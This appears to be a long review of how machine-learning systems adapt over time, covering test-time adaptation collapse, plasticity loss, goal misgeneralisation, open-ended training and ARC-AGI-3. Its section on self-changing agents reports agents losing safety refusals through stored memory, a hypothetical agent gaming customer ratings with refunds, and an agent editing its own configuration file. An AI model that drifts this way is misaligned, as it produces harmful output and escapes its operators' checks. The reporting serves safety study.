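| Method | Shorter test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
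| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step. ETA minimises entropy but ignores predictions that are too uncertain or too similar to earlier ones, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. CoTTA and ETA both appeared to work on the shorter test. EATA did well on all of CCC with this network, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium version, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. Every earlier method that trained the weights therefore collapsed in at least one setting. The only earlier method in the table that did not collapse just recomputes the normalisation statistics, starting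 afresh with each batch, so it accumulates no errors.

Press and colleagues proposed RDumb as a baseline. It runs ETA and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. This works because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 batches and then slowly declining. On separate data, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 batches, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000, so the interval hardly matters once it is long enough. With one of nine networks, RDumb did worse on the hard version than no adaptation, scoring 8.0% against 9.3%.

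RDumb resembles the restart strategy from the theory of dynamic regret, but it discards information because the model has been training on its own errors, whereas the restart strategy does so because the environment has changed.

### Deciding when and what to reset

RDumb resets on schedule even if the model is working well. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, propose Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which watches for signs of collapse instead. For each batch, it averages the logits over all images, converts the average into probabilities p̂_c, and computes the concentration

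C_t = Σ p̂_c ln p̂_c

C_t is the entropy with its sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, it is −6.9 if the probability is spread evenly, −0.69 if two classes share it equally, and 0 if one class has all of it. ASR resets when C_t rises above C̄, a moving average of its past values. After each reset, C̄ starts again from a high value, which delays the next reset.

ASR also restores only some of the layers. The share is

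r_t = r_0 + λ_r (C_t − C̄)

so a bigger jump in concentration leads to a more extensive reset. It starts from the output, because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there. If a network has 15 layers and r_t is 0.5, ASR resets the last eight.

Lim and colleagues added ASR to several existing methods and compared it with RDumb's fixed schedule. ASR did best with ROID, which continually mixes some of the original weights into the current ones.

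| Method (ResNet-50) | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The reported 44% improvement on the hard version is relative to an accuracy of 15.4%, and the model still gets almost four images in five wrong. With a vision transformer, ASR's lead over RDumb's schedule on the hard version was smaller, at 28.1% against 25.7%. ASR's results may also be slightly inflated, since Lim and colleagues tuned its settings on a small held-out part of that version.

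Varying the interval between resets and resetting only part of the network both seem to matter. In a test on part of CCC, the full ASR method scored 21.4% on the hard version, compared with 17.2% when resets came at a fixed interval of 20,000 batches and 16.0% when every reset covered the whole network. When each kind of damage lasted for a random time, RDumb's schedule did slightly worse than no resets (16.0% against 16.5%), while ASR scored 21.6%.

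Many of ASR's resets still do harm. In a test with ETA, about 38% of them lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, compared with 40% of RDumb's. But ASR's harmful resets lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points on average, compared with 11.6 for RDumb's, and the model took 32 batches to recover instead of 214. ASR therefore gains a good deal from limiting the damage that bad resets do.

A high concentration of predictions may also be correct, as when a wildlife camera sees only deer for an hour. Lim and colleagues respond that the moving average will also rise if the data are usually unbalanced, and that even unnecessary resets improved accuracy in a controlled test. ASR also kept its lead when similar labels arrived close together.

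### Whether collapse is still a problem

Many adaptation methods use two copies of the network. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's:

teacher_n = β × teacher_{n−1} + (1 − β) × student_n

CoTTA introduced this design to test-time adaptation, usually with β = 0.999. The averaging smooths out sudden errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) disputes the suggestion that averaging inherently prevents collapse, which it attributes to the survey by Maharana and colleagues. After n steps, the original weights make up a share β^n of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, so it has picked up their errors and passes them on to the next student.

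They tested four such methods on five benchmarks with two batch sizes. They repeated each test sequence 20 times, except for CCC, which is already long. In 21 of the 40 cases, accuracy was at least a point below that of the unadapted model. Keeping the teacher fixed at the original weights reduced this to three cases.

A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On the repeated ImageNet-C with batches of 64, CoTTA scored 52.8% with its moving teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. But a moving teacher can do worse over a longer run. In another test, a moving teacher with β = 0.9999 led after 20 repeats but had fallen well below the fixed one after 100, so an operator who stopped at 20 would have chosen the wrong method for the longer run.

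These results apply to RDumb as well. With batches of ten images, it averaged 51.5% on new visual styles from DomainNet, below the unadapted model's 54.7%. Sójka and colleagues did not test ASR, and the longest run in the ASR paper is about as long as CCC, so it is not yet known whether ASR solves the problem. Newer methods still include safeguards. For example, the method in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) stores one representative of each class and restores the original weights if the model assigns more than a quarter of them to the same class.

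*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It found no collapse for Tent or EATA on a stream of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and Tent's accuracy on one kind of noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned. However, the stream had only 256 batches, compared with about 117,000 in a CCC run.

Even CCC is short compared with a deployment, since a camera filming at 30 frames a second would produce its 7.5 million images in just under three days. CCC also holds the unadapted model's accuracy roughly constant. This makes the comparison fair, but it means that a reset always returns to an equally useful starting point. In open-ended deployment, the original weights would go out of date. For example, resetting a 1969 portrait classifier in 2013 would restore weights fitted to the hairstyles of the 1960s. None of these tests includes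 concept shift.

### Forgetting and elastic weight consolidation

The oldest worry about continual learning is forgetting. If a network learns to recognise birds and then trains only on cars, nothing in the new training preserves the weights it used for birds, so it may lose the ability to recognise them. Mixing old examples into the new training data helps, but operators may lack the space or permission to store them.

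Elastic weight consolidation instead adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after the earlier task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how much the earlier task depended on that weight. In practice, one estimates it by averaging the square of the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Suppose two weights each move by 0.5, and F is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With λ = 1, the first move adds 2.5 to the penalty and the second adds 0.025, so the network will tend to learn the new task by changing the second weight.

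ASR uses a version of this penalty to recover useful knowledge after a reset. Lim and colleagues compute F from the loss on unlabelled data and replace θ* with an average of past weights. On a cycle of four kinds of damage repeated 20 times, ASR with ROID scored 43.0% on the last round with the penalty and 41.2% without it. This setting favours retaining old knowledge, because every old condition comes back.

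The benefit is less certain when earlier conditions do not return, as the method's mixed results in Wild-Time suggest. An operator could reduce λ or let old values of F decay, but choosing how fast to do so again requires some idea of how the world will change.

### When networks stop learning

A network could remember everything it has learned and still lose the ability to learn new tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested this with a problem they call Continual ImageNet. Each task is to distinguish two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses, which gives about half a million possible tasks. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on new images of that pair, and moved on to the next. All training labels were correct and the tasks did not get harder, so a fall in the test score could only mean that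 the network was learning less well.

The best networks scored about 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better, and in some cases worse, than a linear network, which has no hidden layers for learning features. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. The network design and settings affected when the decline began, but it was severe across a wide range of choices. Some common techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, made the decline worse.

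In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, starting with five classes and adding five at a time while continuing to train on all the old ones. Because more classes make the problem harder, they compared the network at each stage with a new one trained from scratch on the same data. The continually trained network did better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes. By the time it had all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

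They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, the robot got worse after improving for about three million steps, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. A reinforcement learning system's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so its data distribution can shift even when the environment stays the same.

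Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. In a typical network, an inactive unit contributes nothing to the output, so training does not adjust its incoming weights, and the unit can stay inactive. Weights had also grown large, and many of the remaining units were redundant.

Continual backpropagation was the most effective remedy. It is ordinary training, except that at each step it gives a tiny fraction of the least-used units new random weights, like their initial ones. This eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and, together with a mild penalty on large weights, largely prevented it in the robot. On ImageNet, a penalty on large weights was enough by itself to keep performance improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues write that continual backpropagation maintains plasticity "indefinitely". No finite experiment can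 show that, but the method clearly outlasted standard training.

Continual backpropagation, like ASR, resets part of a network and leaves the rest alone, but the two methods address different failures. Test-time adaptation collapses because it lacks correct answers. The networks in these experiments failed even though they received correct answers or rewards throughout, so better feedback alone would not have prevented the failure.

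### Plasticity in language models

The ImageNet experiments used small networks and an artificial sequence of tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents tokens (words or parts of words). The models cycled through English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian up to 48 times, training on 5 billion tokens of each language at a time.

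After each cycle, the experimenters trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the sequence. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve during this training, where a larger area means slower learning. They then discarded the copy and continued with the original.

The 5-million and 12-million models became slower at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle, while the 83-million model slowed only after the seventh. Larger models first benefited from the other languages, and for the 314-million model the area fell by more than 1.5% before it began to rise. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size.

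Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity in models trained on a constant mixture of languages. This agrees with the result for the robot on a constant floor and suggests that long training can be harmful even without abrupt changes. They measured several possible causes, such as growing weights and dormant units, but found none that explained the problem.

It is unknown how far this applies to the largest language models, which have thousands of times as many parameters as the ones in this experiment. If the decline starts late enough, it may never matter in practice. The measure compares each model with its own first cycle. It shows that learning slowed down, but a slowdown of a few per cent would be far less serious than the failure of the walking robot. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, experiments on models with more than a billion parameters covered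 only eight tasks, which may be too few for the effect to appear.

### Retraining from scratch

Most operators avoid these problems by not updating their models continuously. Dohare and colleagues describe the usual practice as discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together. Starting from fresh weights avoids the loss of plasticity, and including the old data makes forgetting unlikely. For a large language model, each retraining can cost millions of dollars.

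Retraining from scratch also takes more compute as the data accumulates. If each year brings one unit of data, retraining every year on everything so far takes 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 units of training over ten years. Continuing from the previous weights and training only on the new data takes 10. Replaying one unit of old data each year after the first raises that to 19.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared these options on real web text in *TiC-LM*, updating language models through 114 successive Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024. Continued training with a suitable learning-rate schedule and a fixed share of older text in each update reached about the same loss on held-out web text as retraining from scratch, with 2.6 times less computation. Replaying older text was essential for general web pages but less useful in some specialised subjects, where it could hinder learning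 about recent developments.

This is among the strongest evidence for continual updating, because the drift is real and covers more than a decade. It does not contradict the plasticity experiments, which measured how quickly a model could learn an unfamiliar task after long training. A model might keep up with gradual changes in web text while becoming slower at learning something quite different. Language models also have the advantage of not needing separate labels, because the next word in a text serves as the label. Most other systems do need them. A hospital retraining a sepsis alarm, for example, has to establish which patients had sepsis.

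Retraining also takes time. If a company trains a new model every year and needs three months after collecting the data to train and test it, the data are three months old when the model enters service and fifteen months old when its successor replaces it. Their average age in service is nine months. Retraining every three months with the same preparation time would lower the average to four and a half months but roughly quadruple the cost. No schedule helps with a change that happens the day after release, such as a blackout or a new kind of attack.

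When data drifts slowly, as web text does, a delay of some months is often acceptable. But Thomas and colleagues found that, over longer periods, the text in one collection could change by as much as separate collections differ from each other. They also found signs of a sharp rise in machine-written text after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A company that retrains on recent web pages is therefore increasingly training on the output of other models, and perhaps of its own earlier ones.

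### Agents that change themselves

Agents can learn without anyone scheduling an update. They may store lessons from past tasks, write tools for later use, rearrange their own procedures or train on data they generated. Any of these changes could improve task performance while weakening a safety property that nobody was measuring.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They compared agents before and after the agents changed their own model weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it accumulated a memory of its earlier work, and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights stayed the same, so the change came from the stored memory.

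This can happen to an agent without an attacker. Suppose a customer service agent records which past answers earned high ratings, and most of those answers involved a refund. It may start to offer refunds to people who only wanted information. The ratings accurately measured customers' satisfaction but left out the cost of refunds to the company. Entropy minimisation fails in a similar way, since a model's confidence can increase while its results get worse.

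The experiments with agents are shorter than those with image classifiers. An agent typically changes itself over a set of benchmark tasks and then takes a safety test. This shows that safety can decline, but not whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse over a year of use. The fall in refusals comes from one kind of agent and one set of harmful requests, so it does not estimate how often deployed agents become unsafe.

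Resetting an agent is harder than resetting an image classifier. Clearing its memory would remove the harmful lessons, but also the user's preferences and the record of unfinished work, and would not undo emails the agent had already sent. A partial reset requires knowing which entries caused the problem. Operators can keep dated copies of the memory, tools and instructions, and repeat the safety tests after each change, much as Qi and colleagues recommend. The OpenClaw agent with the nightly job that edited its own configuration file would have needed testing every night.

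## Tests of agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent can get into unfamiliar situations by acting, because each action affects what it encounters next. Experiments with games show that varied training prepares agents for new levels, but mainly for levels built from the same elements as the old ones. Language models have recently gone further by working out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. But each game is self-contained, so success is weak evidence that a model could keep adapting for months.

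### How an agent's mistakes change what it sees

A delivery robot's wrong turn changes what it sees next, whereas a classifier that mislabels a portrait still gets the same next portrait. If the robot needs 50 correct moves in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete only about 61% of its routes without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰). After a mistake, it may be somewhere its training runs rarely reached, where further mistakes are more likely.

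Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so the agent experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, but only the mistakes that are possible in its training environments. If those environments are a handful of fixed game levels, the agent can also succeed by memorising sequences of moves.

The standard test scores agents on levels they did not train on. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from 2019, generates its levels by algorithm, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and then score it on others without further training. They call this zero-shot generalisation. The test levels usually come from the same generator as the training levels, so they are in-distribution. A good score shows that the agent has not merely memorised its training levels, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if the generator changed.

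### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent on a changed version of CoinRun, a Procgen game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

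In training, moving right and moving towards the coin had earned exactly the same reward, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Their formal definition requires that the agent gets little reward in the new setting and that, on average, its behaviour τ satisfies

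p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of that behaviour under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward, and the right side is its probability under a mixture of policies that pursue no reward. An agent that acted at random would not meet this condition, so its failure would count as a loss of capability instead.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so raw scores can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in about 59% of levels with moved coins, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the entire difference.

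Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training greatly reduced the failure, even when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze, where an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for that corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

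Sometimes the training data do not determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and training had not distinguished between the two.

Randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels is an easy remedy, but somebody first has to realise that the position might change. Open-ended training is meant to automate the choice of what to vary.

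### Levels that get harder as the agent improves

The simplest way to vary training is to generate levels at random. Many will then be too easy to teach the agent anything, and others will be impossible. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis, describes methods that instead look for levels on which the agent has high regret:

regret(π, θ) = V_θ(π*) − V_θ(π)

Here θ describes the level, V_θ(π) is the expected return (total reward) of the agent's policy π on it, and π* is the best possible policy for that level. This regret is a gap in performance on a single level, whereas dynamic regret adds up losses over time. The gap is zero if the agent already plays as well as possible or if no policy could succeed.

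The best policy is usually unknown, so a method called PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its return in place of V_θ(π*). The agent that the designers want to make robust is the protagonist. Suppose a generator proposes four levels in which the agents must reach an exit:

| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
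| Exit behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monster near the exit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lava across the direct route | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The generator's reward is the estimated regret, so it learns to produce more levels with lava. (If it were rewarded simply for the protagonist's failure, it could produce only levels with walled-off exits.) The protagonist practises on the lava levels and its return there rises to 0.7, which cuts the estimated regret to 0.1. The monster level now has the highest regret, at 0.2, so in the next round the generator produces more levels with monsters, or perhaps with monsters and lava together.

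If this process reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the protagonist's policy solves

min_π max_{θ ∈ Θ} regret(π, θ)

where Θ is the set of levels the generator can produce. The policy then has the smallest possible worst-case regret over that set. This is a strong guarantee, but training need not reach an equilibrium, and Samvelyan lists the conditions for convergence in two-player games as an open question.

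The regret estimates can be wrong too. If a level is solvable but the antagonist can't solve it either, its estimated regret is zero and the generator isn't rewarded for producing it. Some later methods replace the antagonist's return with the highest return the agent itself has ever achieved on the level. This fails when the outcome depends on chance. If reaching an exit gives a return of 1 but the exit opens at random only half the time, the highest return is 1 and the expected return is 0.5, so the estimated regret stays at 0.5 even when the agent plays perfectly. As with the television that displays noise, more training can't make the outcome predictable.

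### Results from PAIRED and its successors

Samvelyan tested PAIRED in MiniHack, his framework for building small dungeon games. The generator could place four objects in a room of 5 × 5 squares, using walls, lava, a monster and a locked door. The protagonist trained only in these rooms, but it also improved on larger levels it had never seen. One of these levels was the hardest version of a two-room task, on which a standard agent had made no progress even when it trained on it directly.

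Unlike PAIRED, its successor Prioritized Level Replay generates levels at random. It keeps those with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL, another successor, also edits the levels it keeps. Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, extends the idea to games with two opposing players by choosing a level and an opponent together. The difficulty of a level can depend on the opponent. For example, a winding maze might be easy against an opponent that charges straight ahead and hard against one that hides. In Samvelyan's example with three opponents and four levels, separately choosing the level and the opponent with the highest average regret produces a pair with a regret of 0.4, while the highest regret of any pair is 0.6.

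Tests on 13 human-designed levels of a laser-tag game and 21 tracks based on Formula 1 circuits compared MAESTRO with six combinations of older methods. None of these levels or tracks appeared in training. MAESTRO's agents had the best overall results in both games. On a smaller selection of levels and tracks, they also beat specialists that had trained on the test level for the same number of updates. The specialists had not met MAESTRO's agents before, so part of MAESTRO's advantage may have come from practice against more varied opponents rather than on more varied levels.

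### Whether the space of levels limits robustness

The guarantee for regret-based training covers only the levels in Θ, just as a guarantee from distributionally robust optimisation covers only the distributions in its chosen set. The laser-tag generator, for example, varies only the grid size, the walls and the starting positions, so it will never produce a laser that bounces off walls.

Agents can perform well in environments the guarantee doesn't cover, as the move from small rooms to larger dungeons shows. But the larger dungeons, like the human-designed laser-tag levels, are mostly new arrangements of familiar elements. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) call variations that random generation could reach "near OOD", and reserve "far OOD" for different games, such as backgammon for an agent trained on chess. They argue that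 most work on open-ended reinforcement learning assumes environments that don't differ dramatically from one another. The environments in the PAIRED and MAESTRO experiments fit that assumption. MAESTRO's opponents do keep improving, which adds novelty that no designer specified in advance, but they still play by the same rules.

Agents can also have serious weaknesses in a familiar environment. TiZero, an agent for simulated eleven-a-side football, trained for 45 days, and its developers claimed that it had mastered the game. Samvelyan compared TiZero with 48 of its earlier versions and three simple built-in bots, searching for starting positions of the players and the ball from which one of them would do better. In about 90% of the positions the search collected, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and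 failed to stop a slow-running opponent.

The search kept the worst positions it could find, so the 90% is not a failure rate for ordinary play. On random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the alternatives. TiZero learned from a hand-designed curriculum and games against itself, so its failures are not evidence against regret-based training, but they do show how much an average score can miss. Training on the positions found would be an obvious next step, but the search would then have to be repeated, because the retrained agent could have different weaknesses.

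Samvelyan used a similar search to find prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. The search fills a grid of risk types and attack styles, and he acknowledges that fixing these categories in advance limits what it can find. He suggests letting the search add categories as it discovers new kinds of attack, but this would still require a way to recognise when an attack fits no existing category.

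### Changing the rules

Researchers can change the rules after the agent has learned them, instead of generating more levels. SAIL-ON, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, encouraged such work. This work separates the abilities to detect a novelty, characterise it and adapt to it. For example, a system can detect that a chess piece moves differently without identifying the new move, and a system that has identified the move may still need a new strategy. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*. They argue that a fully developed system should become better at handling adverse events by encountering them.

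Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, measured how much a change of rules harms strategies that cannot adapt. One of their games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Under the normal rules, each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. They ran tournaments between 30 strategies under these rules and again under 20 other sets of payoffs.

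Multiplying every payoff by 100 changed nothing, as expected. Giving a lone cooperator a far higher payoff than a lone defector helped strategies that cooperate often. Across the 20 changes, the average scores of players who always cooperate or always defect ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65, where 0.5 is an even result. Scores for tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, barely varied.

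Kejriwal and colleagues attribute this stability to tit-for-tat's greater sophistication. A simpler explanation is that tit-for-tat keeps copying its opponent even when the payoffs change. The number of rounds each player wins can then differ by at most one, whatever the payoffs are, so tit-for-tat's score is likely to stay near one half.

Their scores are also relative, which can hide large effects. Under one set of payoffs, both players get 60 points if they make the same choice and 20,000 each if they make different ones. Every strategy then scores 0.5, and the paper concludes that the choice of strategy is irrelevant. Strategy no longer affects who wins, but two players who learned to choose differently would earn over 300 times as much as two who always chose alike.

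The other game was two-player poker, with ten strategies and five rule changes, such as a new ranking of hands. Swapping the players' hands before they were revealed had the largest effect, shifting the average share of the money by about 0.09. A player that acted at random had the highest average score under the new rules. The researchers attribute this to random play having no pattern for a rule change to disrupt. But under the normal rules, this player had won 76% of the money against one of the more elaborate strategies, so its high score partly reflects how weak some of its opponents were.

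These experiments show that the damage depends on both the strategy and the change. They can't show how well an agent would recover, because none of the strategies learns a new way to play. The changes also came between tournaments. Samothrakis and colleagues propose a harder test in which the rules can change abruptly mid-game, for example by making a rook move like a bishop. They want agents to cope with no model of the new game and only five to ten demonstrations. They report no results from such a test.

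### Learning a game while playing it

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to testing adaptation. It contains 135 small interactive games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, find out what its actions do, infer the goal and reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all the games.

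The score for each level compares the number of actions with a human baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players:

score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

A model that needs 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level. A model can therefore solve many levels slowly and still get a low total. A total of 63% could come from using 26% more actions than the baseline on every level, or from playing efficiently on some levels and failing others.

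When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.37%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the record then rose to 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also includes results from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning setting switched off, far more than it scored on the Standard harness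 with maximum reasoning.

The size of this gap suggests that remembering earlier work matters at least as much here as reasoning at each step. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such general settings fair, but not harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. The distinction matters because Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, had scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

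It is less clear how unfamiliar the games still are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic already knew the benchmark's format when it built Opus 5, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on a separate private set of puzzle games, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles but doesn't prove it. CLIP's success with drawings also raised the question of whether the model had trained on similar examples.

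Even so, the rise from below 1% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that current systems can adapt to new rules from little experience. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. It can do this without changing its weights because what it learns is in its notes and context. It also gets real feedback, which test-time adaptation lacks, because every action has a visible result.

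ARC-AGI-3 does not test some of the abilities a model would need to adapt over months. A model can start each game afresh, so it never has to decide which of its old notes are out of date, and an error in its notes can't affect its work a year later. Exploring is also less risky in a puzzle, where a bad move loses a few points, than in someone's inbox, where it may be impossible to undo. People had also shown that every game was solvable, which nobody can guarantee for problems in an open world.

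Results from the two harnesses suggest that memory could become the main difficulty. Results within single games differed by 37 points depending on what the software preserved, and a system in service for a year would have far more to preserve, condense or discard. Researchers could test this by giving one agent a long series of games, letting it keep its memory throughout, and bringing back some early games with different rules.

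## The argument that machine learning ignores unforeseeable change

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning has largely ignored the difference between games, whose designers decide in advance what kinds of surprise can occur, and the real world, where nobody decides this. They are right that most methods depend on somebody foreseeing how the world can vary. Their inference that systems trained this way will stay fragile is less convincing, because language models have since coped with some tasks that seemed to support it.

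### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Economists call the latter Knightian uncertainty. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down this year but can estimate how many will. An insurer in 1921 could not have priced a policy against computer viruses. Lehman and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" roughly to mean "unknown unknowns", although the two ideas differ slightly, since people can think of an event and still have no basis for giving it a probability.

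The argument's main example is an agent that decides which wild mushrooms to eat. It has learned from edible and deadly kinds, and its neural network separates the two by the size and thickness of the cap. It then finds a kind it has never seen, with measurements like those of edible mushrooms. Eating it would be safe if the training data included every kind of mushroom, but in an open world it could be a new and deadly species, so the agent should leave it alone.

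Lehman and colleagues define robustness to Knightian uncertainty as the capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations that nobody could foresee. An agent that leaves the unfamiliar mushroom alone fails gracefully because it only misses a meal. An uncertainty estimate might flag the mushroom as unfamiliar, but the agent would still have to choose the right response. Doing nothing is not always safe, since cars that stopped during the San Francisco blackout blocked the streets.

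Their argument has five premises:

1. An open world keeps producing kinds of situation that nobody could have listed or assigned probabilities to.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to cope with them.
3. The formal problems that machine learning researchers study leave such situations out, or require the experimenter to specify them.
4. Optimising a system hard for a closed world can make it more fragile in an open one, much as an airline that carried only enough fuel for the planned route would save money until something went wrong.
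5. Evolution has produced robust organisms without any formal problem, so there are other ways to achieve robustness.

The paper concludes that machine learning ignores unforeseeable change, and that robust systems will probably require methods that address it directly. It reports no experiments of its own.

### What existing remedies ask of the experimenter

Lehman and colleagues review the existing remedies, starting with scale, where more training data covers more rare situations. They call the results powerful, but cite jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) and invented references as signs that wide coverage isn't enough.

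Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. For example, an agent might train on thousands of mazes, each with its exit in one of the four corners. In a new maze, its best policy is to check the corners and then follow a practised route. It never has to learn how to deal with a locked door. Meta-learning replaces a fixed set of situations with a fixed set of tasks, which the experimenter still chooses. Continual learning lets the tasks change, but researchers have concentrated on keeping systems from forgetting earlier ones. Lehman and colleagues know of no case in which either approach handled many qualitatively new situations over a long deployment.

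Safe reinforcement learning prepares agents for disturbances such as noisy observations, usually within limits that the experimenter sets. Adding noise to the positions of cars may make a driving policy more careful, but it will never introduce a new kind of vehicle, such as the first electric scooter. Tests of zero-shot generalisation use new environments, but people still decide how those environments vary. Open-ended training automates part of that decision, mostly within one class of environment and for short tasks.

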